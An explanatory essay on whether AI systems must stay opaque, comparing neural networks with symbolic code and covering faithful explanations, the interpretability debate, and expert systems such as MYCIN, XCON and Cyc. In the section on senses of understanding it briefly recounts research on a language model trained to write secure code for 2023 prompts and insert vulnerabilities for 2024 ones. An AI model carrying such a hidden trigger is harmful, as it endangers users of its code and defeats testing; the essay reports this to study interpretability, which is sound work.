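# Will AI systems remain opaque? Neural networks, symbolic code, and the trade-off between expressiveness and explainability

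## What does it mean to understand an AI program?

An AI system is opaque if people cannot explain its behaviour from its internal parts, even with full access to them. Today's large language models, the programs that write text in chatbots and coding assistants, are opaque in this sense. Their developers can inspect every number inside a model but usually cannot tell why it gave one answer rather than another. Some people think this is because the models consist of numbers rather than statements that a person could read. Others think that any program with as much knowledge of the world would be just as hard to understand. Judging between these views first requires distinguishing neural networks from symbolic code.

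### Neural primitives and symbolic code

A neural network is a program made of simple numerical units. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed factor, adds up the products and passes on the sum; many units pass on zero instead if the sum is negative. The factors are the network's weights, and the number a unit passes on is its activation. Units, weights and activations are the neural primitives.

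A network of three units can compute the size of the difference between two thermometer readings, x and y. The first unit has weight 1 on x and −1 on y, the second has −1 on x and 1 on y, and both replace negative sums with zero. The third unit adds their activations, with weight 1 on each. For readings of 7 and 3, the first unit outputs 4, the second computes −4 and outputs 0, and the third outputs 4. For readings of 3 and 7, the first unit outputs 0, the second outputs 4, and the third again outputs 4. The six weights are the same for every pair of readings, but the three activations depend on the pair.

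Networks in commercial use are much larger. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay by 1a3orn, mentions blocks of 4096 by 512 by 1024 numbers, which is more than two billion numbers per block.

Symbolic code covers programs, rules, logical formulas and probabilistic models that consist of discrete symbols and explicit operations. The thermometer task can be written as one rule: if x is greater than y, answer x − y; otherwise answer y − x. The rule and the network give the same answer for every pair of readings.

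A small causal model is another kind of symbolic code. John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* uses a textbook example with five variables. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Given probabilities for these links, a computer can reason from causes to effects or from effects to causes, for instance inferring rain from wet pavement and an idle sprinkler. The names "rain" and "sprinkler" help human readers, but the calculation would be the same if random strings replaced them.

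### The learning algorithm and the learned content

People write the learning algorithm for a large network rather than setting its weights by hand. The algorithm is a procedure that adjusts the system from data, and it produces the learned content that the system uses to compute its outputs. For the thermometer network, the algorithm could start with random weights, feed in 7 and 3, and find that the output is 1.5 when it should be 4. It then works out for each weight whether a slight increase would bring the output closer to 4, moves every weight a little in the direction that helps, and goes on to the next pair of readings. This method is called gradient descent, and nearly all large networks are trained with some version of it.

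After many rounds, the network may end up with the six weights given above. It may just as well end up with first-layer weights twice as large and last-layer weights half as large, which compute exactly the same thing. We can therefore learn little from a single weight on its own.

Symbolic systems can learn too. An algorithm that learns a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, finds the question that best separates the examples, splits them by their answers, and repeats this within each group. The algorithm takes at most a page of code, but the tree it produces may have anywhere from five questions to five million.

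So the learning algorithm is short and readable in both cases, and any opacity is in what the program has learned. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while millions of weights hold what it has learned. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks.

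Lillicrap and Kording point out that practitioners who know the learning algorithm can vary it, repair it and apply it to new tasks. But this knowledge does not help much with a question about how a particular trained network responds to a particular picture.

Having all of a neural network's weights is not enough to understand it. A researcher can read or change any weight or activation and rerun the network as often as they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Lillicrap and Kording accept that this amounts to a complete description of the computation, but report that neither they nor anyone they know could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. The weights specify what each unit does to its inputs, but an explanation would have to say whether the network relies on ears, whiskers and fur or on something else. Since 2019 researchers have found meanings for many individual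 parts of networks, but Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

### Four senses of "understand"

People on both sides of the dispute use "understand" for several different achievements. Four of them matter here, in rough order of strength.

The weakest form of understanding is being able to predict a program's behaviour. This doesn't require examining its internals, since one can run it on many inputs and extrapolate from the outputs. But testers can only try a finite number of inputs, and the program may behave differently on others. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. A tester who used only prompts set in 2023 would have predicted the model's behaviour on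 them perfectly and wrongly concluded that it always writes secure code.

We must also know what each part stands for. In the thermometer network, the first unit's activation is the amount by which x exceeds y. The standard is more demanding for a unit in a language model. Barez and colleagues give the example of a unit that stands for the concept of blue. Its activation is large wherever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero elsewhere, and when researchers alter the activation, the model's output shifts towards or away from things that are blue. The effect on the output matters because a part can vary along with something in the world without playing any role in the answer. If nobody has established the meaning of a weight, variable or node in this way, it is an unlabelled part, even if it has a name.

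A person who knows the algorithm can also explain, step by step, how the parts together turn input into output. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet, as Lillicrap and Kording note, three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Anyone who knows those rules understands the player. No such list of rules is known for Go, although neural networks play it better than any human.

In the most demanding sense, understanding a program means proving that a property holds for every possible run. This is easy for the thermometer network. The first two units never output a negative number and the third only adds, so the answer is never negative, whatever the readings. Testing could not establish this, because there are infinitely many pairs of readings.

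In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton divides transparency a little differently, into transparency of the whole model (simulatability), of its components (decomposability) and of the training algorithm (algorithmic transparency). A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it at once and work out its output by hand, as with a decision tree of a few levels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats simulatability as the most demanding of the three, so that a simulatable model also has the other two kinds of transparency. But *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" in another sense, for a model whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny. A giant network with published weights would arguably meet that definition, so it helps to check what an author means by "transparent"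 before agreeing or disagreeing.

The four senses can come apart even in a program of five lines:

```
read n (a whole number above zero)
repeat until n = 1:
    if n is even, replace n with n / 2
    otherwise, replace n with 3n + 1
print n
```

Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs can predict that the program will print 1, as it has for every number tried, but knows nothing about how it works. A technician who has a list of the parts (a store for the current number, a test for evenness, a halving step, and a step that triples and adds one) without their order knows what each part stands for but doesn't know the algorithm.

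Anyone who reads the five lines knows the algorithm completely, but still has no quick way to predict how long a run will take. Starting from 26 the program needs 10 steps, from 27 it needs 111, and from 28 it needs 18. The reader also can't prove that the program always stops. The claim that it does is the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics. People have checked an enormous range of starting numbers without finding an exception, but nobody has an accepted proof.

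A different property of the same program is trivial to prove. The loop ends only when n equals 1, and the line after it prints n, so every run that finishes prints 1. A person could prove this without reading the two lines inside the loop, because it holds whatever they do. The order from weak to strong is therefore only rough. A short program with clear parts can have properties that resist proof, and one property of a program can be provable even when the rest of the program is not understood.

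### Expressiveness and succinctness

Claims that powerful models must be hard to explain usually involve either expressiveness or succinctness. Expressiveness is the range of functions that a class of models can represent. Succinctness is how compactly the class can represent a given function.

Suppose a lamp should light when an odd number of switches on a panel are up. This rule can be written as a list of all the switch settings that light the lamp, or as a diagram that goes through the switches in order and tracks only whether the number of up switches so far is odd or even. With 4 switches, the list has 8 entries and the diagram has 7 question nodes. With 20 switches, the list has 524,288 entries and the diagram has 39 nodes. Both notations are symbolic, and both can represent every possible wiring of lamp and switches, so they are equally expressive.

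*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) defines succinctness precisely for logical languages of this sort. A language L₁ is at least as succinct as L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every sentence α of L₂ has an equivalent sentence β in L₁ with |β| ≤ p(|α|), where |α| is the size of α. By this definition, the flat list is not as succinct as the diagram, because its length doubles with each new switch and so outgrows every polynomial.

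A richer vocabulary does not always make formulas much shorter. *Modal Fragments* (2026) cites Pratt's 1975 theorem that if two sets of logical connectives can each express every true-or-false function, then formulas in one are at most polynomially longer than equivalent formulas in the other. Adding "if and only if" to "and" and "not" therefore saves only a modest amount of space. The list of switch settings grows so quickly because it has to stay flat, with no formulas nested inside others.

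A design can be better on one of these two properties and worse on the other. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) compare two neural network designs, assuming that each number has a fixed precision. Recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, can recognise a strictly wider class of patterns than transformers, the design behind most language models. But some patterns that fit into a small transformer require an exponentially larger recurrent network.

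Bergsträßer and colleagues observe, however, that more succinct notations typically make it harder to check what a description implies, because the checker has to unfold everything the description packs together. A compact notation may also be unpleasant to read. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages that people can read and write with some ease from languages designed for computers to answer questions quickly. They remark that the most powerful languages of the second kind do not suit human readers, even though they are symbolic.

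### Plausible and faithful explanations

Explainability is how easily a person can be given a true and usable account of why a system did what it did. The account must be true because an explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about how the system reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output.

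The thermometer network shows how an explanation can sound right but be false. Given readings of 7 and 3, the network subtracts each number from the other, discards the negative result, and outputs 4. Someone asked to explain that answer might say that the network identified 7 as the larger number and subtracted 3 from it. The arithmetic is correct, but this explanation describes the symbolic rule, not the network. Anyone can check this in a network of three units, but nobody can simply inspect billions of them, so a false explanation of a larger network may go unchallenged.

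Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on reasons that played no part in the forecast. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People need an explanation because they don't know how the model reached its output, so they can only say whether the explanation sounds convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models reputed to be readable by design, whose readability they think must be proved.

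Researchers therefore turn to indirect tests. If an explanation identifies certain input words as decisive, they delete those words and see whether the output changes. They also scramble the model's weights at random and see whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a method that produces the same explanation before and after the scrambling explains nothing about the model. The paper also requires an explanation to imply what would happen if somebody altered the state it describes, so that an experiment could prove it wrong.

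None of these tests is decisive. They rest on different assumptions, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their results can vary across tasks and models. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation shorter than the computation it describes must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that researchers ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use.

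### The dispute

The best-known complaint about what present-day AI is made of comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, he writes that nobody has any idea what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers". He thinks pictures of a network's attention don't help someone who needs to know whether it was planning to kill people. Many readers have concluded that researchers should build AI from something more legible, but Yudkowsky also expects that the thoughts behind the numbers would be alien to human beings even if people could see past the numbers.

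*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* replies that the difficulty comes from the subject matter. A program that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, has to encode an understanding of nearly everything people write about. 1a3orn predicts with high confidence that any such program would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its components. No one has built a symbolic program of that ability to test the prediction. The essay grants that researchers had not deciphered the great majority of weights in models of that size, but holds that patient work can decipher them.

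People who disagree about whether AI programs are opaque often argue about different things because they conflate three questions: how large the program is, whether its parts have known meanings, and whether people can predict its behaviour or prove anything about it. Symbolic code might do better than neural networks on one of these and no better on the others.

Some also hope that a capable system could explain itself, which would make the choice of material less important. Barez and colleagues count research on models that interpret their own internals among the main directions of their field. A language model will readily give a fluent account of its reasoning when asked. Whether that account is faithful depends on whether the model has any access to the causes of its output, and fluency is not evidence that it does.

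## Would symbolic code be easier to read than a neural network?

The five-variable model of rain and sprinklers looks far easier to read than a neural network. John Wentworth thinks most of this ease comes from the variable names, and he tests the idea by removing the names.

### The sprinkler model without its names

Suppose that on a summer day the chance of rain is 0.1, the chance that the sprinkler runs is 0.5, and neither affects the other. The pavement is wet if it rained or the sprinkler ran, and wet pavement is slippery:

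```
if summer: chance of rain = 0.1, chance of sprinkler = 0.5
wet = rain or sprinkler
slippery = wet
```

The pavement stays dry only if both causes are absent. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the chance of wet pavement is 0.55. Someone who sees wet pavement should put the chance of rain at 0.1 / 0.55, or about 0.18. If they also see that the sprinkler is idle, the chance of rain rises to 1. Most people would reason in much the same way, without the numbers.

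Here is the same model with meaningless names:

```
if g1: chance of g2 = 0.1, chance of g3 = 0.5
g4 = g2 or g3
g5 = g4
```

Given that g4 is true, a computer still raises the chance of g2 from 0.1 to 0.18, and to 1 if g3 is false, because the calculation never used the names. A reader can follow every step but can't tell what the program is about. Wentworth adds that the same model could describe his sleep. In that version, the season affects the temperature of his bedroom (g2) and how much he exercises, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much he gets done the next day.

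Wentworth grants that causal models were never meant to connect their variables to things in the world, but he thinks that interpreting a neural network consists of making this connection. To check that a node named "tree" in a logical model stands for trees, a researcher would have to ignore the name and do the same work as for a unit in a network. Wentworth claims that nobody is any better at doing this for logical models than for networks. He even sees some luck in the success of neural networks, because their parts have no names that could mislead researchers.

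The stripped model is still easier to read than a table of weights. A reader can see that g4 needs only one of g2 and g3, and that g1 can affect g5 only through g4. Some researchers therefore distinguish structural interpretability, which the model keeps, from naming interpretability, which it loses.

A variable's name can also be well founded, as when an engineer connects the variable to a rain gauge and calls it "rain". But the name can become misleading without any change to the code. If a gardener moves a sprinkler next to the gauge, "rain" will be true on dry days. Many ordinary software bugs arise this way.

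### McDermott's complaint

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) raised the worry about names in the symbolic AI of his time. Many programs then stored knowledge as a semantic network, a set of concepts joined by links such as "is a". A program might represent the idea that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). McDermott advised programmers to replace key names with gensyms, meaningless names generated by the computer, and see whether they still admired the system. With one such replacement, the fact becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought looked "much more dubious".

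McDermott had the same advice for a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and so assumes what he ought to show. The researcher should call the loop G0034 instead, then try to convince somebody that it carries out some part of understanding. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics", and *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts how the researcher Melanie Mitchell later included the temptation to use them in her own list of fallacies about AI.

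Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of giant inscrutable matrices, has also warned people not to trust the words in symbolic code. His essay *Truly Part of You* makes the test stricter by replacing all the names, so that nobody could tell whether G1071(G1072, G1073) was about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

McDermott and Wentworth draw different lessons from the same test. McDermott was criticizing a program whose HAPPINESS node had no connection to anything that would make it about happiness. Wentworth's sprinkler model does have content, but the reader can no longer tell what it is. People can work out the meaning of a part that has enough connections. If g2 tends to be true when air pressure falls and umbrella sales rise, somebody will soon guess that it means rain. The parts of a program that modelled the whole world would have many such connections, so people could in principle work out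 what they mean. But they would have to do this one part at a time, as they now do with neural networks.

### Does the difficulty come from the subject?

1a3orn argues that the difficulty comes from the subject matter, using a comparison with images. A network trained on images builds detectors for lines, then for curves, then for eyes and faces. 1a3orn says language covers more than images do, because people also write about things that might exist and things that could not. A program that predicts writing should therefore be harder to read than one that recognises images, whatever notation it is written in.

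The essay lists cases where people have read the matrices, to show that the matrices are not to blame for the opacity. Researchers have fully worked out some small networks. In larger ones they have found units for Pokémon and for Catholicism, and they have altered a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These cases show that people can read some matrices, but not that symbolic code would be just as hard to read. Showing that would require comparing two equally capable programs, one made of numbers and one of symbols, and no such pair exists for predicting text.

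The comparison is possible on a much smaller task, clock arithmetic, and there the network is harder to read. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. One line of code can calculate this by adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. Networks trained on this kind of arithmetic can learn a roundabout method that represents the numbers as waves and combines the waves. Researchers did decipher this method, which is a success for interpretability, but written out in Python it would still be harder to follow than the one-line version. Clock arithmetic is simple, so the extra difficulty must come from the network's method.

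Neel Nanda leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks. In remarks quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" because of "all kinds of complexities and messiness". He does not expect researchers to understand enough to give robust guarantees. One known source of this messiness is superposition, where a network uses the same units for several concepts. Nanda is talking only about networks, however, and a symbolic program of the same ability might be messy too.

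### Who tells the program that tires are black?

Suppose a huge team of programmers wrote a chatbot entirely by hand, in well-commented Python. The program runs a chess engine when a user wants to play chess, and functions that count syllables and check rhymes when a user wants a poem. Its long table of facts includes an entry that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changes the entry to Canada, penguins appear in the program's poems about Canada and vanish from its poems about Antarctica.

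This program would contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, and people would know what its parts mean. So knowledge of the world doesn't by itself make a program unreadable. 1a3orn's argument also needs the premise that nobody could produce such a program with GPT-4's abilities.

The argument for that premise can start from any ordinary fact, such as that tires are usually black. Either a person typed this fact into the program or the program learned it.

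If people type in all such facts, the code becomes enormous. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988) estimated that a program for one human mind would contain about three million items. He allowed 100,000 for words and concepts, 100,000 for general knowledge, 100,000 for goals and 600,000 for things a person can recognise or do, such as faces and movements. The rest, over two million, are personal memories. He assumed that people learn one new thing every waking minute for 70 years and forget nine-tenths of what they learn.

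An AI doesn't need somebody's childhood memories, and without them the total falls below a million items, which a large team could conceivably write. But an item may be far longer than a sentence. "Tires are usually black" fits on one line, but the ability to recognise a tire in a photograph takes more than that. Cherniak calculated that if a mind held ten million items, the upper end of his range, the brain would have room for about 60 typed pages per item. A program that predicts all human writing also needs the knowledge of a great many people.

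Cherniak took for granted that the mind runs on rules and representations, as symbolic AI did, and was not thinking of giant matrices. He still concluded that the mind's program would be a huge "kludge" of inelegant shortcuts, full of branches and interdependent parts, and that nobody could reasonably establish that it was the right one.

If the program learns that tires are black, the code that people write can stay short, but the learned content has no names. An algorithm that learns causal models might create node 48,113 and link it strongly to node 20,077. Someone then has to work out that the first stands for tires and the second for black, which is the same task as working out what a unit in a neural network stands for.

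Some researchers hope to automate the naming. One approach uses ordinary language to guide programs that write other programs, so that the learned parts correspond to concepts people already have words for. Another uses language models to replace scrambled names in code with sensible ones. This could save a lot of labour, although it is unclear what English name would fit a great mathematician's half-formed hunches. McDermott's test would also apply to the results, because a name chosen by a language model is a guess about what a part does, and somebody has to check it.

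### Counting the unlabelled parts

Wentworth's title claims that neural networks are not less interpretable than the alternatives. A commenter agrees with the essay's main point but thinks the title goes too far because it ignores the number of parts. Suppose a task takes N unlabelled parts in a neural network and M in a probabilistic program, with M much smaller than N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to read. If M is a trillion and N a quadrillion, the program may still be easier to read in some technical sense, but nobody can read either. The commenter expects a probabilistic program with general human-level abilities to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections, and would have preferred a title saying that such programs can be giant inscrutable messes too.

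A more practical example from the same debate compares an image classifier that is a network with 100 million weights to one that is 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. The Python is less inscrutable, but on this view the difference isn't huge.

The Python may be easier to read than that suggests. Suppose a person needs one hour to work out what each part means and works 2,000 hours a year. The million names in the Python would take 500 working years, and the 100 million weights in the network would take 50,000. A company with 500 analysts could finish the Python in a year, but the network would take them a century. One person could read neither program, but the company could feasibly read the Python.

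This calculation is crude because weights and variable names are different kinds of things. A single weight often has no meaning by itself, as in the thermometer network, so researchers look for larger patterns instead. M also might not be far below N. A probabilistic program flexible enough to fit anything may need about as many parameters as a neural network. A probabilistic program can use far fewer if people already understand the process well enough to constrain the model, as in many physics experiments, or if the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn.

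### What symbolic structure adds

Counting names also leaves out the advantages of knowing how the parts fit together. Suppose researchers studied a neural network for years and discovered that it contains a vast causal model and updates its probabilities by a standard rule. Their colleagues would call this a breakthrough, even if nobody knew what most of the nodes stood for. People who build an AI out of a causal model know this much before training begins. They also know that the program can only combine probabilities in the ways the rule allows, whereas a network's weights might carry out almost any computation. This is probably the best argument for symbolic code, because it holds even without the names.

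Discrete code is also easier to rewrite without changing what it does. Take this line from a program full of nonsense names:

```
g7 = not (not g3 or not g4)
```

The rules of logic guarantee that it means the same as `g7 = g3 and g4`, whatever g3 and g4 stand for. Similarly, a programmer who recognises that 300 lines carry out a standard calculation can replace them with one call to a well-known library. A computer could try thousands of such changes and keep the ones that make the program easier to follow. But rewriting removes only needless complexity. A program that recognises tens of thousands of kinds of object has to contain the details that distinguish them, so it will still be long after any rewriting.

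A proof about a program's code doesn't show that the program's symbols match the things they stand for. If a driving program contains the rule "if g12, brake", a proof may establish that the car brakes whenever g12 is true. But the engineers want to know whether the car brakes for pedestrians, and that depends on whether g12 becomes true when a real person steps into the road at dusk.

Being discrete isn't enough to make code readable. Engineers can round a neural network's weights to a few bits each and turn the network into a circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, but the circuit's parts would still have no known meaning. Proofs about software tend to be easy when programmers wrote it with proof in mind and very hard when the program is arbitrary. Learned code would share the advantages of software written for proof only if the learning algorithm could produce no other kind.

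### Large programs that people can read

Defenders of probabilistic programs point out that people already maintain large symbolic models of the world. The Unity game engine simulates moving objects, Pixar's RenderMan simulates light, and GLEAMviz simulates the spread of epidemics. Each may be too complex for any one person to know completely, but an engineer can find and read the code RenderMan uses to handle reflections, which nobody can do with a language model's knowledge of reflections.

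These programs show that size alone doesn't make code opaque. They are readable because people wrote them, named their parts, and built on theories from physics and epidemiology. A model of everything would also have to cover why some people think it gauche to wear white after Labor Day, and which trick to try first on a hard inequality. Programmers have no theory of how to write such knowledge down.

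Learned programs can be readable too if people design the space of programs that the algorithm searches. Some systems learn handwritten characters as small programs for drawing them. Others learn formulas for a series of measurements, and a person can tell from the formula whether the series has a trend or repeats itself. A model of the whole world might be a billion times more complicated than the character programs, and nobody knows whether the approach would work at that scale.

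Even small symbolic models aren't guaranteed to be readable. In *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, a discussion among users of a language for statistical models, one contributor says that such models can be "utterly opaque" if their writers made no effort to be understood. The contributor defends them on the grounds that writers can make them understandable and that other people generally expect this. Coding assistants can also write understandable code, and often produce tidy code with sensible names, but the knowledge they draw on to write it stays in their weights.

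### Does intelligence need many uniform units?

All of this assumes that a symbolic program could match the abilities of a large network. 1a3orn doubts it, and suggests that general intelligence may require an enormous number of simple, uniform, connected units. Evolution seems to have made animals smarter by giving them more neurons. Humans' extra neurons made childbirth dangerous, and birds, which can't have heavy heads, pack smaller neurons more tightly. Engineers spent decades on specialised programs for translation, speech and vision, but networks that a student could assemble overtook those programs within a few years. 1a3orn states explicitly that these examples don't prove the claim.

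If the claim is right, matrices may be the most readable option. A computer multiplies them in a fixed order, and anyone with a copy can read every number. Biological neurons are harder to study because they fire at irregular times, and measuring the strength of even one connection in living tissue is difficult.

The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks. Evolution works by small changes and cannot plan, so it would favour designs that improve when more of the same is added, even if better designs exist. For example, animals evolved legs, but engineers mostly use wheels to cover ground efficiently.

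A second reply is that a computer chip can run a program that people can read, even though the chip is made of transistors, which are simple, uniform units in enormous numbers. Even if intelligence needs such units at the lowest level, it doesn't follow that the software must consist of them.

The history of chess programs is harder to dismiss. They played very well with hand-written rules for judging positions, but networks eventually replaced those rules too. The rules might have kept improving if people had kept working on them. 1a3orn's side can answer that even if a readable program exists for every task, it may be practically impossible to find without first training a network. Intelligence also involves handling subjects for which nobody has worked out rules that a programmer could write down.

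Wentworth and McDermott have shown that symbols do not come with meanings, so switching to symbolic code would not reveal what the learned parts stand for. Their critics have shown that code can still be easier to work with, because its structure is known in advance, proofs about it are easier, and it may have far fewer parts to decipher. 1a3orn's prediction that any program with the abilities of GPT-4 would be hard to read is plausible but untested. Whether it holds depends on how large M is for such a program, and on whether people could keep millions of symbolic parts organized as the program grew.

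## Did large symbolic programs stay readable in practice?

Since the 1970s, engineers have built programs out of hundreds, thousands and eventually millions of symbolic parts, so there is evidence about whether such code stays readable. Many people still hope it does. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, says symbolic AI avoids the "black box" problem because people can understand it.

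### MYCIN and the reasons behind its rules

MYCIN was a program from the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. This is one of its rules, slightly simplified from the version that Scott, Clancey and colleagues print in *Methods for Generating Explanations*:

```
Rule 009
if   the gram stain of the organism is negative
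and  the organism is round
then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8)
     that the organism is Neisseria
```

The gram stain is a dye test that divides bacteria into two groups, and Neisseria is a genus that includes one cause of meningitis. MYCIN stored the rule in the programming language LISP. Its developers built all the rules from only 60 basic operations and wrote an English template for each, so the program could print any rule in English, including rules added later.

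A doctor could type WHY to find out why MYCIN had asked a question. The program then printed the rule that needed the answer and the goal that the rule served. Typing WHY again showed the next goal up, and typing HOW showed the rules or answers that had established a conclusion. To support these commands, MYCIN kept a record during each consultation of its goals, the rules it had tried for each goal, and whether each rule had succeeded.

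In one sample consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, MYCIN printed a rule for finding the organism's category. When the doctor typed WHY again, it printed a rule that used the category to find the organism's identity. The doctor also typed HOW about the organism's gram stain, and MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

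These explanations were faithful because the program showed the rule it was applying. William Clancey, who had worked on them, therefore expected little trouble building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. But students also needed to know why a rule was right and why one question came before another, and MYCIN didn't have this information. Clancey concluded in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that much of the knowledge behind the design was not in the rules.

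An edited version, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can blacken the permanent teeth, but the rule doesn't mention either effect. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, such as when the infection could kill the child and discoloured teeth may be an acceptable harm.

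Other rules were misleading. The rule linking alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis applied only to patients older than 17. The age limit was there to keep the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but a reader could take it for medical evidence about age. MYCIN could also ask about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason. It tried its rules in numerical order, and the alcoholism rule was number 535 while the steroid rule was number 543.

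Even the numbers were hard to interpret. Clancey found that they generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. The 0.4 that the steroid rule assigned to the bacterium E. coli may therefore not be simply a probability, though it looks like one.

When researchers asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to untangle the rules for a successor program, NEOMYCIN. He later came to think less of the reasons given for rules. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he calls them design rationales supplied after the fact, which help the next person interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

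A student could follow each step MYCIN took and still not know whether it was right or when to ignore it. Size was not the main problem, since the program had only a few hundred rules.

### XCON became expensive to change

XCON, originally called R1, worked out how to assemble the VAX computers that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold. Customers could choose from about 400 components, and most orders were unique. The program added any parts the customer had forgotten and drew diagrams showing where everything went. It was written by John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, not the Drew McDermott who advised programmers to replace names with gensyms.

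In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott recalls that the first version of XCON, in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. Five months later it had about 750. He was surprised that special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that the program had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week.

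According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98%. But Soloway and colleagues report that people found it harder and harder to change, and DEC created a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

One difficulty is that a rule in such a system doesn't tell the reader when it will apply. The program compares all its rules with the current state of the order, and if several fit, it tends to choose the one that matches more facts. Suppose it contains these two rules:

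```
rule A: if a board needs a slot,
        use the first free slot
rule B: if a board needs a slot and controls a disk,
        use the last free slot
```

Rule B overrides rule A for disk controllers, but nothing in rule A indicates this, so anyone who edits rule A has to know that rule B exists. In a program of 6,200 rules, more than 19 million pairs might interact like this. Yen, Juang and MacGregor write in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* that people who write large expert systems usually don't specify well what each rule is for, which makes the rules hard to understand and modify.

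XCON was nevertheless much easier to work with than a neural network. People changed about 3,100 rules a year and the program kept configuring computers, whereas nobody maintains a language model by deliberately rewriting half its weights. Much of the work came from changes in DEC's products, which would have required updates to any other program for the job. Maintainers could still read XCON, but reading it took more and more labour.

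### Cyc tried to write down common sense

Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements. Cyc can infer that seeing your daughter would make you smile, because it contains the statements that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. Scientific American reports that Cyc now contains more than 25 million such statements, called axioms.

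Cyc has been useful in other AI projects, and it helped inspire Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of more than 500 billion facts. But after four decades, the Cyc project has not produced a program with the abilities of GPT-4. Cyc has far more axioms than the three million items that Cherniak estimated for one human mind, although an item could be much longer than an axiom.

A deeper problem is that common sense has many exceptions. The axiom that people love their children is easy to read, but some people don't love theirs. The axiom's writers could add conditions about estrangement, illness and so on, but those conditions would need exceptions of their own. Axioms that are easy to read are therefore often false, and making them more accurate makes them longer and harder to read. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, thinks turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad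 idea".

### Programs that nobody wrote

A computer can also search for a program or circuit by making random changes and keeping those that work. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used this method in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) to look for a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. His computer generated random settings for 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip, tested each design on the chip itself, and bred new designs from the better ones for thousands of generations.

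The final circuit performed its task with surprisingly few parts and without a clock, which engineers would normally use to time the signals. Its design was a string of 1,800 bits that fixed what each cell did and where its wires went. Thompson could read every bit, but the bits alone didn't explain how the circuit worked. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he disabled them. It also worked worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. The search had produced a circuit that relied on physical effects in that particular piece of silicon, which the bits did not describe. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much of the circuit's behaviour, but not all of it.

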